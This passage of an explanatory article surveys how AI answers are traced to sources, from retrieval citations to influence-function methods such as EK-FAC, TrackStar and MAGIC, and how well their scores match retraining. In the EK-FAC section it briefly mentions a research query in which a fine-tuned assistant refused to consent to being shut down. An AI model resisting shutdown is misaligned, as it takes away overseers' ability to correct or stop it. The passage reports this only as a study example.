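# Showing users which sources shaped an AI answer, and whether that justifies trust

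## What it means to say a source shaped an answer

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce an answer by predicting one word or word fragment at a time. Many chatbots now show sources beside the answer, as numbered links, a side panel of web pages, or sometimes passages from the text the model learned from. Researchers call connecting an answer to its sources "attribution". The term can mean that a source caused the answer or only that a source agrees with it, and a reader looking at a numbered link usually cannot tell which.

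*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses the question "What is the diameter of the moon?" as a running example. A chatbot with no web access might answer 3,475 kilometers. Another might search first, open a NASA page of moon facts, give the same figure and link the page. The linked page looks like the source of the second answer. The first answer seems to have no source, though the number must have come from somewhere.

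### What training leaves behind

A model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that turn text into a probability for each possible next word. During training, a program feeds the model one passage after another. For each passage, it compares the model's predictions with the words that came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make those words more likely. The model keeps no file of its training text, but if a passage is repeated often enough, the weights can reproduce it word for word. Information held in the weights is called parametric memory.

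In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked how a model learns individual facts. They took partly trained versions of OLMo, a model whose training data is public, and added invented passages to its further training, including one about the fortieth government of Mars. After every step they measured the probability the model gave to a key phrase. The probability jumped as soon as the model had trained on the passage, then fell as training continued on other text. Facts accumulated through many such small gains, each partly forgotten. Ten identical copies of a passage produced bigger jumps than ten paraphrases, but the model also forgot them faster, and by the end the probability was about the same in both cases.

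A model's knowledge of a well-known fact comes from a great deal of text. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), small models learned invented facts quickly over the first 300 or so exposures, and their learning levelled off near 1,000 exposures. For one late version of OLMo, *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.93 between how often a fact appears in the training data (on a logarithmic scale) and how likely the model is to recall it.

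If a thousand training pages each give the moon's diameter in their own words, removing one and retraining the model will almost certainly not change its answer of 3,475 kilometers, but removing all thousand might. Each page contributed to the answer, even though no single page was necessary. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses "redundancy" to mean this repeated support for a fact, rather than duplicated text. Nor can anyone find the source by inspecting the model's parameters, because no single parameter encodes a fact, as Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) note in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*.

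Sometimes no training document states the fact that a model gives in its answer. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) further trained GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements of the distance and direction between known cities and a place called "City 50337". Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometers away, and none of the statements gave the place's real name. The model could still say that City 50337 was Paris and answer questions about its country and food. This ability was unreliable across tasks, especially in smaller models, but it shows that a true answer can draw on thousands of statements without any single page that states it and could be linked to as its source.

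Guesswork has the same effect. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) presents TrackStar, a method that ranks training passages by their estimated influence on an answer. In one example, the model correctly completed a sentence saying that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. The top-ranked passage was a biography of a Californian political scientist with the same first name. The model may have guessed the city because it associated the name with Ethiopia.

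### What retrieval adds

Retrieval-augmented generation, which Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, leaves the weights alone at the moment of answering. Their system cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and turned each chunk, and each incoming question, into a list of numbers that stands for its meaning. It fetched the chunks closest to the question, placed each one next to the question, and let the model write. The probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* was then a weighted sum over the fetched chunks *z*:

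p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The first factor is the relevance score the retriever gave the chunk, and the second is the probability the model assigned to the answer given that chunk. Current chatbots usually put several documents into one prompt instead. In both designs, a person can read the retrieved text, delete it and run the question again, whereas deleting a page from parametric memory would mean training a new model.

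However, a model that fetches a page can still draw on its parametric memory. On one set of questions, the system of Lewis and colleagues answered correctly 11.8% of the time when none of the fetched chunks contained the answer. Fetched text and parametric memory can even contribute to the same phrase. When the system wrote a quiz clue naming *The Sun Also Rises*, one chunk strongly influenced the word "Sun" but had little influence on the rest of the title. Given only "The Sun" and no documents, the same underlying model completed the title. So the NASA page linked beside the moon's diameter may have supplied the number, or the model may have produced it from memory.

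### Influence and support

Whether a source influenced an answer and whether it supports a claim in it are separate questions. A source influenced an answer if the answer would have been different without it. It supports a claim if the claim follows from the source's content, whether or not the model used it. The table shows how the two combine, using three cases adapted from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) and one from the TrackStar experiments.

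| | The source supports the answer | The source does not support the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The source influenced the answer** | A model takes "Berlin" from a fetched page that names Berlin as the capital of Germany (Wallat and colleagues). | A recording note for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra ranks as the top influence on the answer that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany (Chang and colleagues). |
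| **The source did not influence the answer** | A model produces "Berlin" from parametric memory, then cites a page that happens to agree (Wallat and colleagues). | A model produces "Berlin" from parametric memory, then cites a page about the city's nightlife because the word appears there (Wallat and colleagues). |

Wallat and colleagues call a citation in the top left cell faithful. On the screen, it looks identical to a citation in the cell below, with the same answer and the same link.

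Worledge and colleagues gave the distinction its technical names. Corroborative attribution finds sources that support a statement. Depending on how strict the standard is, a source must contain the same words, a valid paraphrase, or text from which the statement logically follows. The definition doesn't involve the model, so if a different model gave the same answer, the same documents would corroborate it.

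Contributive attribution finds training sources that mattered to a particular model by comparing it with a counterfactual model trained on everything except the source in question. Most methods measure how much the probability of the answer would change. Worledge and colleagues suggest testing whether its meaning would change. If the original answer is "3,475 kilometers", a document contributed if the model trained without it would answer "at least 3,000 kilometers", but not if it would answer "3,475,000 meters". This stricter standard is closer to what a reader would understand by "this source shaped the answer", since the probability can shift a good deal without changing a word of the answer.

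*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) extends the contributive idea from training data to text in the prompt, where it takes little compute to remove a sentence and check whether the answer becomes less probable. The paper also gives the clearest reason for wanting influence as well as support. If a model misreads an article and states something false, a search for support finds nothing in the article that backs the statement, while a search for influence leads to the sentence the model misread.

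Researchers disagree about how to treat a page that supports an answer but did not influence it. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, describe a documentation page that correctly says the command df.append() works in version 1 of the Python library pandas. If the model's weights already hold that fact, deleting the page doesn't change the answer, so a removal-based method scores the page near zero. Trinh and colleagues count this as a failure of the method, since the page contains exactly the knowledge the answer needs. The score is correct under the counterfactual definition, which seems worth keeping because it separates whether a page influenced an answer from whether it supports that answer, and a reader may need to know each. But their practical worry stands, because a near-zero score can mean either that the page is irrelevant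 or that the model already knew what it says. A system that discards low-scoring pages may therefore discard the best evidence for checking the answer.

Brink and colleagues use "contributive attribution" for the coarser question of whether an answer came mainly from the model's weights or from the prompt. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) also sorts methods by where the information is stored, into parametric (in the weights) and non-parametric (outside them).

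### Trust that follows the evidence

People who build source displays often hope they will make users trust the answers. Whether that is a good outcome depends on the answers. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes trust, an attitude of the user, from trustworthiness, the system's capacity to do what the user is counting on. Either can exist without the other. On this account, trust is warranted only if trustworthiness causes it. If a user trusts a system because of its polished interface, that trust is unwarranted even if the system is excellent, because the user would still trust it if it got worse.

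They therefore propose an experiment in which one measures trust, secretly makes the system worse or better, and measures trust again. The part of trust that changes with the system's quality is the warranted part. For sources, one could keep the links and the layout but lower the quality of the answers. If readers stay just as confident, the links were raising their confidence as a polished interface would, regardless of how good the answers were. Trust in an answer is then warranted when it rests on evidence that tracks whether the answer is reliable.

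In one of their illustrations, a doctor seems more trustworthy for citing respectable studies. The patient doesn't need to understand the studies, only to know that they are respectable and that their claims match the doctor's. An AI answer with links is similar. The reader can often judge from a website's name whether it is respectable, but has to open the page to check whether its claims match the answer.

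Trust is also hard to observe, so many experimenters instead measure reliance, which is what people do with the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 such studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found the measures still fragmented. The core idea is fairly stable. Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Overreliance is accepting wrong answers, and underreliance is rejecting right ones.

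A single accuracy figure hides the difference. Suppose a chatbot gets 90 of 100 questions right. One reader accepts every answer and ends up with ten false beliefs. Another rejects 20 answers, including all ten wrong ones, and ends up with no false beliefs but loses ten correct answers. Both made the correct call 90 times, but only the second was telling good answers from bad. This is why Raees and Papangelis do not count mere compliance with an accurate system as appropriate reliance. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) found that explanations of AI advice had rarely produced appropriate reliance.

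### True of the model, useful to the reader

Jacovi and colleagues observe that information about a system's reasoning may be accurate and easy to follow yet irrelevant to what the user cares about. If TrackStar ranked the Amsterdam recording note correctly, the note belongs at the top of a list of influences, but it gives no reason to believe or doubt that the Munich orchestra is German. Knowing which store an answer came from, the weights or the prompt, has the same limit. Brink and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a model's internal signals that could tell the two apart with high accuracy, but they stress that an answer from the right store can still be wrong.

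A source can just as easily support an answer it did not shape. Suppose a model answers "Berlin" from parametric memory and then attaches a page that agrees. Presenting the link as the origin of the answer would be false, but the page is still good evidence for a reader who wants to know the capital of Germany. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, makes a related distinction between cues that make an answer easier to check and cues that only make it look more authoritative. A link can be either, depending on whether anyone follows it and what they find.

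The two kinds of information can also be used together. Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose that a statement is less likely to be accurate if the passages that influenced it do not support it. On that view, an influence display can warn users of possible errors, provided that a person or program also reads the passages. Some answers need no display. In *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) point out that "grass is green" needs no source, while a newsworthy claim does.

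The available displays mean different things. Influence functions rank training examples by how much each one is estimated to have pushed the model toward its answer. Corpus matching highlights passages in the answer that also occur in the training text. Citations link statements to pages fetched for the question. Self-reports, the subject of *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), are the model's own statements about what influenced it. Training data records list the datasets used to train a model, with their makers and terms of use, and describe the model as a whole rather than any one answer.

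Two tests apply to every such display. The first is whether it accurately reports what it claims to report. Checking a claim that a source influenced the answer means comparing the answer with what the model does without that source, while checking a claim that a source supports the answer means reading the source. The second test is whether the display helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. This requires an experiment with people in which some of the answers are wrong, because measurements of the model alone can't settle it.

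## How influence functions trace an answer to training examples

Influence functions estimate how a model's answer would change if one example had been missing from its training data. This change is called the leave-one-out effect. Measuring it directly means retraining the model without the example and comparing how the two models respond to the same question. For a language model, the comparison is usually between the probabilities they give to the answer.

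Nobody can directly measure the effect of removing each passage from a large model's training data. Chang and colleagues, who built TrackStar, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 365 million passages of web text. Testing every passage would take 365 million more training runs. Even that might not be enough, because training starts from random weights and goes through the data in a random order, so two runs on identical text produce slightly different models. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, note that the leave-one-out effect is highly sensitive to this randomness.

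It also has the weakness with repeated facts described earlier. A full solution would compare models trained on every possible subset of the data. For *n* examples, that means 2ⁿ training runs, which *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a software library for data attribution, calls infeasible for even tiny datasets. Practical methods therefore estimate the effect of removing one example at a time, and add up these estimates to get the effect of removing a group.

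### The influence formula

Influence functions use calculus instead of retraining the model. They come from Frank Hampel's 1974 work in robust statistics, the study of how far a few unusual data points can distort an estimate. Koh and Liang (2017) brought them into deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

The formula starts from the loss, a number that measures how badly a model predicts an example. For a language model, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the text, so if the loss on an answer rises by 0.01, the answer has become about 1% less probable. θ is the list of all the model's parameters, and L(*z*, θ) is the loss on example *z*. Training adjusts θ to minimize the average loss over the *n* training examples.

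The gradient of a loss, written ∇L, has one number for each parameter, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training on an example moves the parameters against the gradient of its loss. The Hessian, H, is a square table of the average loss's second derivatives. They measure the loss's curvature, which is how its gradient changes as the parameters move. A small move in a direction of high curvature can raise the average loss more than a long move in a flat direction.

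Koh and Liang derive the formula in a few steps:

1. Where the average loss is lowest, its gradient is zero, because the pulls of all the examples cancel out.
2. Now give one example *z* slightly more weight by adding ε · L(z, θ) to the average loss. Its extra pull upsets the balance, and the lowest point shifts by a small amount Δ.
3. Moving by Δ changes the gradient of the average loss by about HΔ. At the new lowest point the pulls cancel again, so HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ) ≈ 0. Solving for the shift gives Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹∇L(z, θ), where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian.
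4. Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing *z* means setting ε = −1/n. The parameters then shift by (1/n) H⁻¹∇L(z, θ).
5. To find how the loss on a query *q* changes, multiply this shift by the query's own gradient.

The result is the influence formula:

change in the loss on q when z is removed ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(q, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The training gradient gives the direction in which the example pulls the parameters, and the query gradient shows whether moving that way helps or hurts the answer. The inverse Hessian accounts for what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training examples. A single example can move the parameters far in a direction that the rest of the data barely constrains.

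A positive score means removing the example would make the answer less probable. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) calls such an example a proponent of the answer, and one with a negative score an opponent. Many papers leave out the factor 1/n, which doesn't affect the ranking, and some reverse the sign because they measure the effect of adding weight to an example.

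### A worked example

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and predicts θ for every question. Its loss on a data point *y* is ½(θ − y)², and its training data are 1, 2 and 6. The average loss is lowest at the mean, so θ = 3. For a query whose correct answer is 2, the loss is ½(3 − 2)² = 0.5.

Retraining without the 6 gives θ = 1.5 and a loss of 0.125, so the true leave-one-out effect is −0.375. In the formula, the gradient of the loss is θ − y, which is 1 for the query and −3 for the 6. The second derivative is 1 everywhere, so H = 1. The estimate is therefore ⅓ × 1 × 1 × (−3) = −1.0.

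That can't be right, because a loss of 0.5 cannot fall by 1.0. The formula is wrong in two ways. It moves θ only to 2, while retraining moves it to 1.5. It also treats the loss as falling at its initial rate the whole way, but the loss reaches zero at θ = 2 and then rises again.

Now suppose the training data contain 100 copies of each number. The mean is still 3, but removing one 6 changes θ by only −0.01003, and the formula gives −0.01. The table shows the same calculation for all three numbers.

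| Number removed | True effect, one copy of each | Formula, one copy of each | True effect, 100 copies of each | Formula, 100 copies of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.5 | +0.667 | +0.00671 | +0.00667 |
| 2 | +0.625 | +0.333 | +0.00335 | +0.00333 |
| 6 | −0.375 | −1.0 | −0.00998 | −0.01 |

The approximation works well for small changes, and removing a single passage among hundreds of millions is usually a small change. It is less reliable for groups. If someone removes all hundred 6s, the true effect is again −0.375, but adding up a hundred estimates of −0.01 gives −1.0. The same problem can arise when someone asks what the model would say without a newspaper's archive, because the archive is a large group of passages.

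The table also shows how influence differs from support. The data point 1 is the strongest proponent of the answer 2, ahead of the data point 2 itself, in both the true effects and the estimates. This is because the 6 keeps the prediction too high, and the 1 pulls it down more than the 2 does.

For simple models trained on real data, the formula can trace errors to their source. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 24 young children from a dataset of diabetic patients, then trained a model to predict whether patients would be readmitted to hospital. Three of the four remaining children had been readmitted, and the model misclassified many other children. The cause was not obvious from the learned parameters, since 14 of the 127 patient features had larger coefficients than the one marking a child. But when Koh and Liang computed influence scores for one misclassified child, each of the four children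 in the training data was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

### What the formula estimates in a neural network

The hospital model was a logistic regression, whose average loss has a single lowest point that training can reach. Step 1 of the derivation assumes that training has reached this point, and step 3 assumes that the loss curves upward in every direction from it.

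Neural networks break both assumptions. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, to save computing power or avoid fitting the data too closely. Large networks also have many parameter settings that fit the data equally well. The loss is flat in some directions, where inverting the curvature means dividing by zero. It curves downward in others, where the formula shifts the parameters the wrong way.

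To get around this, researchers replace H in the formula with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, G. It is calculated as if the network's outputs changed in proportion to its parameters, and for the usual losses it never has negative curvature. Researchers then add a small constant, λ, to the curvature in every direction so that none is flat. This step, called damping, makes the estimated shifts smaller. In the worked example, λ = 1 would halve every score.

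Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, examined what this altered formula estimates and divided its disagreement with leave-one-out retraining into five parts. Three arise because the formula estimates something other than the result of retraining. It starts from the trained weights, whereas retraining starts from scratch. Its damping keeps the new weights close to the old ones. It also leaves out the improvement in fit to the rest of the data that retraining to convergence would bring. The other two parts are errors in the calculation, from the straight-line approximation and from inverting the curvature inexactly. In the neural networks they tested, the first three parts accounted for most of the disagreement.

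The formula does closely approximate another quantity, which Bae and colleagues named the proximal Bregman response function. It measures how the finished model changes when it is adjusted to undo its fit to one example, with penalties for changing its predictions on the training data and for moving its weights. In one small image classifier, influence scores had a correlation of 0.98 with this quantity and −0.55 with retraining from scratch.

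Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately measure a different quantity from the one people assumed. They consider that quantity good enough for jobs such as finding mislabeled examples, and in one respect better, since it excludes the effect of training for longer. That seems fair for debugging. But a user who reads "this page shaped the answer" will probably think a model that had never seen the page would answer differently. The formula describes a small adjustment to a finished model, so it can miss the page's effects early in training. For this reason, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) expect their scores in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* to miss large reorganizations inside the network.

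### Gradient similarity

Even the altered formula takes far too much computation to evaluate directly, because the Hessian for a model with 8 billion parameters would have 64 billion billion entries. Koh and Liang avoided building the Hessian by using an iterative method to approximate the product of its inverse and the query gradient. They computed this product once per query, then compared it with each training gradient. Approximating the inverse Hessian and computing a gradient for every training example still take a lot of computation.

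The simplest method drops the curvature. Pruthi and colleagues derived its best-known version, TracIn, from a single training step. If the model trains on *z* with step size η, its parameters change by −η∇L(z, θ). The loss on the query then falls by about η∇L(q, θ) · ∇L(z, θ), which is large when the two gradients point the same way. TracIn adds up these products over all the steps that used *z*. Developers don't keep the weights from every step, so the practical version uses a few checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Sindlinger and colleagues simplify this further by comparing compressed gradients at the final weights alone.

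TracIn divides the total fall in the query's loss during training among the examples that produced it, rather than measuring the leave-one-out effect. Pages that repeat a fact therefore each get credit for the training steps they contributed.

Ignoring curvature can make the influence estimates wrong, however. Koh and Liang tested this on a model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left out the Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognize a particular 7. Many of them actually made it harder, because they were quite different from the test image by the model's measure.

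### EK-FAC

Grosse and colleagues kept an approximation of the curvature and applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Their method, eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC), starts from the damped Gauss-Newton Hessian and simplifies it in three steps.

First, EK-FAC treats each layer of the network separately, as if changes in one layer did not affect the curvature in another. Second, it assumes that the two components of a layer's weight gradient, the signals entering the layer and the error signals at its outputs, are statistically independent. This lets it describe the layer's curvature with one table for the inputs and one for the outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature table would have a trillion entries, while the two smaller tables have a million each. Third, these tables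 define a set of directions in which the weights can move, and EK-FAC measures the curvature along each direction from the data, which corrects some of the error from assuming independence.

The curvature needs fitting only once per model. The training gradients are a bigger problem because each is as large as the set of weights it covers. Grosse and colleagues found that loading these gradients from disk would be slower than recomputing them, so they recomputed them for each batch of queries. They compressed the query gradients so that hundreds fit in memory, which let them compare each training gradient with the whole batch before discarding it.

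They also tried keyword search, keeping only the 10,000 passages that best matched each query. This saves a lot of computing, but it misses passages that express a similar idea in different words. An influence method adds the most to an ordinary search when it finds such passages.

The scores cover only part of the model. Grosse and colleagues computed gradients for the layers that process each word fragment separately, which hold most of the weights and had been linked to factual knowledge in earlier research. They treated the attention layers, which pass information between fragments, as fixed. They also studied models before fine-tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. One query was a fine-tuned assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down, but the scores measured what made that refusal probable for the underlying pretrained model.

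Because EK-FAC handles the layers separately, a passage's score can be split into contributions from each layer and each word fragment. The influential part of a long passage can then be highlighted, but the highlighting is easy to misread. If the model learned something by predicting "George" after "President", the highlight appears on "President". Each contribution also reflects information from the surrounding text, so it doesn't show what would happen if that one word were missing.

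### TrackStar

EK-FAC has to go through the training text again for each new batch of queries. TrackStar instead makes one compressed record of every training passage and reuses it for all later queries. Chang and colleagues process each gradient in four steps:

1. **Optimizer correction.** Some parameters habitually have large gradients and would dominate any comparison. During training, the optimizer (the program that updates the weights) keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradient. TrackStar divides each entry of the gradient by the square root of that average.
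2. **Random projection.** It multiplies the corrected gradient by random matrices to reduce it to 65,536 numbers. For the 8-billion-parameter model this is a reduction of more than 100,000 to one. Comparisons between gradients survive approximately, but fine detail does not.
3. **Task-specific curvature.** It estimates curvature from the compressed gradients, giving most weight to those of the queries and the rest to those of the training passages. If every query follows a template such as "is located in the following country", the wording of the template produces a strong shared signal. Without the correction, passages that merely resemble the template rank highly for every question. The correction turns down about 1,000 of the 65,536 components.
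4. **Unit normalization.** It scales every gradient to length one, so that passages with unusually large gradients don't appear at the top of every list.

The score is the product of the two processed gradients, and it lies between −1 and 1. Normalization gives a cleaner ranking but discards the size of the effect. In the worked example, which has only one parameter, the 1 and the 2 would both score +1 and the 6 would score −1. A user therefore can't tell from a TrackStar score how much less probable the answer would be without the passage.

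The task-specific step is also difficult to apply to chatbots. Chang and colleagues could estimate the shared signal from thousands of similar factual queries, but a chatbot receives questions of every kind, so someone would have to decide which ones count as the same task.

The main compromise in methods of this type is how much detail to keep. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) found that keeping more numbers per gradient improved the scores but quickly made the records and the curvature table unmanageable. They compress each record further by storing it as the product of two thin tables. Using this method, they built a reusable index for a 70-billion-parameter model. The index covers 3.8 million fine-tuning examples rather than the model's pretraining text.

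### Following the training run

EK-FAC and TrackStar work from the final weights, so their scores don't reflect when the model saw an example, even though timing can change how much of its effect remains. Suppose the one-number model learns from one example at a time, moving θ a tenth of the way toward each. Training on a 6 pushes θ up, but every later step shrinks that push by a tenth, so only about 12% of it remains after 20 more steps. A 6 seen at the end keeps its full effect, but the influence formula gives both 6s the same score. TracIn scores each 6 by its effect at the time and doesn't account for the later shrinkage.

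Unrolled differentiation treats the model's final weights as the result of a long chain of calculations. It works backward through that chain to find how the final weights would have differed if one example had counted slightly more or less in training. The method doesn't assume that training reached a minimum of the loss, and it can cover several stages of training. However, a direct implementation needs a lot of memory because it uses the weights from every step.

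Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, reduced this requirement with a method called SOURCE. It divides training into segments and assumes that the typical gradients and curvature stay the same within each one. A formula much like the influence formula can then replace the long chain of steps in a segment, using EK-FAC to estimate the curvature. Their experiments used six checkpoints. A segment can also correspond to a stage of training, such as pretraining or fine-tuning. This matters for chatbots because fine-tuning can partly erase what the model learned in pretraining, while ordinary influence functions assume that the final weights are optimal for the data from both stages.

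Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) introduced MAGIC, a method that makes no such simplification. It begins with the gradient of the query's loss at the model's final weights and goes back through training one step at a time. At each step it records how much each example in that step's batch contributed, then passes the gradient back to the step before. Adding up an example's contributions gives the exact rate at which the query's loss changes with that example's weight in training. *GUILD* (2026), a paper on training robots, explains that MAGIC saves memory by keeping only some checkpoints and rerunning short stretches of training to recover the steps between them.

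Ilyas and Engstrom also designed MAGIC to predict how one particular model would have turned out with different training data, keeping the starting weights and the order of the data fixed. Other methods usually aim to predict how a newly trained model would behave on average. Someone asking about an answer they have just received would more naturally want to know about the model that produced it.

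MAGIC still gives a straight-line estimate. On the three-number example, with training run to the lowest point, it would give −1.0 for the 6, the same as the influence formula. Its predictions are nearly perfect when 1% of the training data is removed and get worse as more is removed. It also requires training to respond smoothly, so that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the effect. Many standard training procedures don't meet this requirement. One remedy is to treat the first few hundred steps as part of the starting point, but then the method can't measure the influence of any data used in those steps.

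Each query needs its own backward pass through training, so tracing many queries is slow. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes an attempt to recover the results for many queries at once.

### What each method needs

The methods differ in what they keep and in how much of the original training run they require.

| Method | What it stores | What it drops | Access needed |
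|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | A few checkpoints, or one compressed gradient per example | Curvature, and the way later training alters an example's effect | Weights from one or more checkpoints, and the training text |
| EK-FAC | Curvature tables for each layer, and compressed query gradients | Links between layers, the attention layers, and the order of training | Final weights and the training text |
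| TrackStar | 65,536 numbers per passage, and a curvature table | Fine detail, the size of the effect, and the order of training | Final weights, the optimizer's averages, and the training text |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints, with curvature tables for each segment | Changes within a segment | Checkpoints, step sizes, and the training text |
| MAGIC | Enough checkpoints to rebuild every step | Effects that are not proportional to the change in weight | The complete training run, in a form that someone can repeat exactly |

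Quirke and colleagues advise using the method closest to full unrolling that time and computing power allow. In their test on a small language model, MAGIC was the most accurate, followed by SOURCE, EK-FAC and TrackStar. However, researchers often lack the access that the two most accurate methods require. The developers of open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen release the final weights but not the intermediate checkpoints, so outside researchers can use SOURCE and MAGIC only on fine-tuning they carry out themselves.

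All five methods need the model's weights and the training text. Users of a closed chatbot have neither, so they would have to rely on its developer to compute the scores and report them accurately.

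## How closely influence scores match retraining and readable evidence

Influence scores are estimates. Researchers check them by retraining the model on different data and seeing whether its answers change as the scores predicted. They also read the top-ranked passages to see whether those passages state the fact in the answer. A method can do well on one check and badly on the other, because a passage can influence an answer without supporting it.

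### Agreement with retrained models

The usual retraining check is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers draw random subsets of the training data, often hundreds, and train a new model on each. For each subset, they add up the influence scores of its examples to predict how the new model will do on a query. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the retrained models' results, averaged over queries. It is 1 if the method ranks the retrained models correctly on every query, and about 0 if its rankings are no better than chance.

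LDS depends only on order, so a method can get a perfect score while misjudging the size of every effect. In the three-number example, the formula misjudged the effect of removing each number but ranked the three effects correctly, so the rank correlation across the three retrained models is 1.

Quirke and colleagues ran this check on four methods in June 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on Wikipedia text, then retrained it 400 times and compared the methods' predictions with the retraining results for 50 queries.

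| Method | LDS | Ordinary (Pearson) correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 ± 0.005 | 0.979 ± 0.006 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 ± 0.039 | 0.431 ± 0.048 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 ± 0.015 | 0.295 ± 0.016 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 ± 0.015 | 0.206 ± 0.015 |

The square of the ordinary correlation roughly measures how much of the variation between retrained models the predictions account for. It is about 96% for MAGIC, 19% for SOURCE, 9% for EK-FAC and 4% for TrackStar. TrackStar's low score fits with how heavily it compresses gradients. The two lowest-scoring methods, EK-FAC and TrackStar, are still well above chance, and they are the two in the table that researchers have applied to the pretraining data of models with billions of parameters.

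MAGIC's near-perfect score comes from a short fine-tuning run. In *MathaMAGICal* (November 2026), Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues tested it on longer training runs. They trained models of 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch on a mixture of web text and made-up arithmetic, and asked which blocks of text had helped the models solve a kind of two-step problem that was missing from the training data.

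MAGIC works backward through training, and on the smaller model its gradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at every step. At 0.45%, it would double about every 154 steps, and this run had 30,518 steps. By the end, 44.7% of the scores were no longer finite numbers. Capping the gradient's size fixed the overflow but not the accuracy. The LDS was 0.217 with one random seed and 0.168 with another, and with only 12 retraining subsets per seed, neither result was distinguishable from chance.

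Short stretches of the same kind of training gave much better results. When Lee and colleagues restarted the larger model from a saved checkpoint and traced only the next 100 steps, the LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99 at four points in training. On the smaller model, the LDS fell to −0.08 over a 400-step stretch, but the batch size also changed, so length may not be the only cause. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) analyzes errors in related methods, though not in MAGIC itself. It also identifies the length of the run as a main source of approximation error, along with the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

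The most accurate method has passed this test only on short training runs, but most of a chatbot's information comes from a very long one.

### Different runs, different rankings

Retraining is an inconsistent standard for checking influence scores, because two runs on the same data produce different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats a trained model as one random draw from all the models that the same data could have produced. It defines an example's influence as the difference the example makes to that whole range of models.

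Removing one example from a large dataset only slightly shifts the range of models that training can produce, while models within that range can differ a good deal. Earlier researchers saw influence functions fail to predict the result of leave-one-out retraining and concluded that influence functions were at fault. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy", since detecting such a small shift takes many retrained models.

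They read the LDS as a test of how well a method predicts the average effect over many runs. But an average can hide a large effect. In one experiment, they fitted a curve to a few dozen points and found that removing a particular point barely changed the average prediction but made the predictions vary far more from run to run.

The scores also vary between training runs. *f-INE* (2025) reports that influence functions, TracIn and TRAK (a method that compares compressed gradients) give inconsistent scores to the same example when the training data is shuffled differently. Lee and colleagues ranked the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, and the rankings were almost uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.09).

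What did carry over between runs was the kind of text that mattered. Worked examples and single-step sums took up more than twice their fair share of the most helpful blocks, and also of the most harmful ones. Deleting all the worked examples for part of training left the larger model unable to solve any of the 200 test problems. After a random deletion of the same size, it solved 148. (The worked examples also had the same format as the test, which accounts for some of their importance.)

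This is awkward for anyone who wants to show users a list of pages. Retraining the model supported the claim that worked examples of arithmetic shaped an answer, but not the claim that a particular page did. Users may care only about the model that answered them, but MAGIC, the only method in the table designed to describe a particular model, failed when applied to a full training run.

### Whether the top-ranked passages state the fact

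Retraining an 8-billion-parameter model hundreds of times is not feasible, so Chang and colleagues, who built TrackStar, used other measures. In 2024 they wrote 5,415 facts as sentences to complete, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA", and ranked all 365 million training passages for each one.

To measure support, they used another model to check whether a passage stated the fact, and recorded the rank of the first passage that did. The reciprocal rank is 1 if that passage comes first, ½ if second, ⅓ if third, and so on. They averaged the reciprocal ranks over all the facts.

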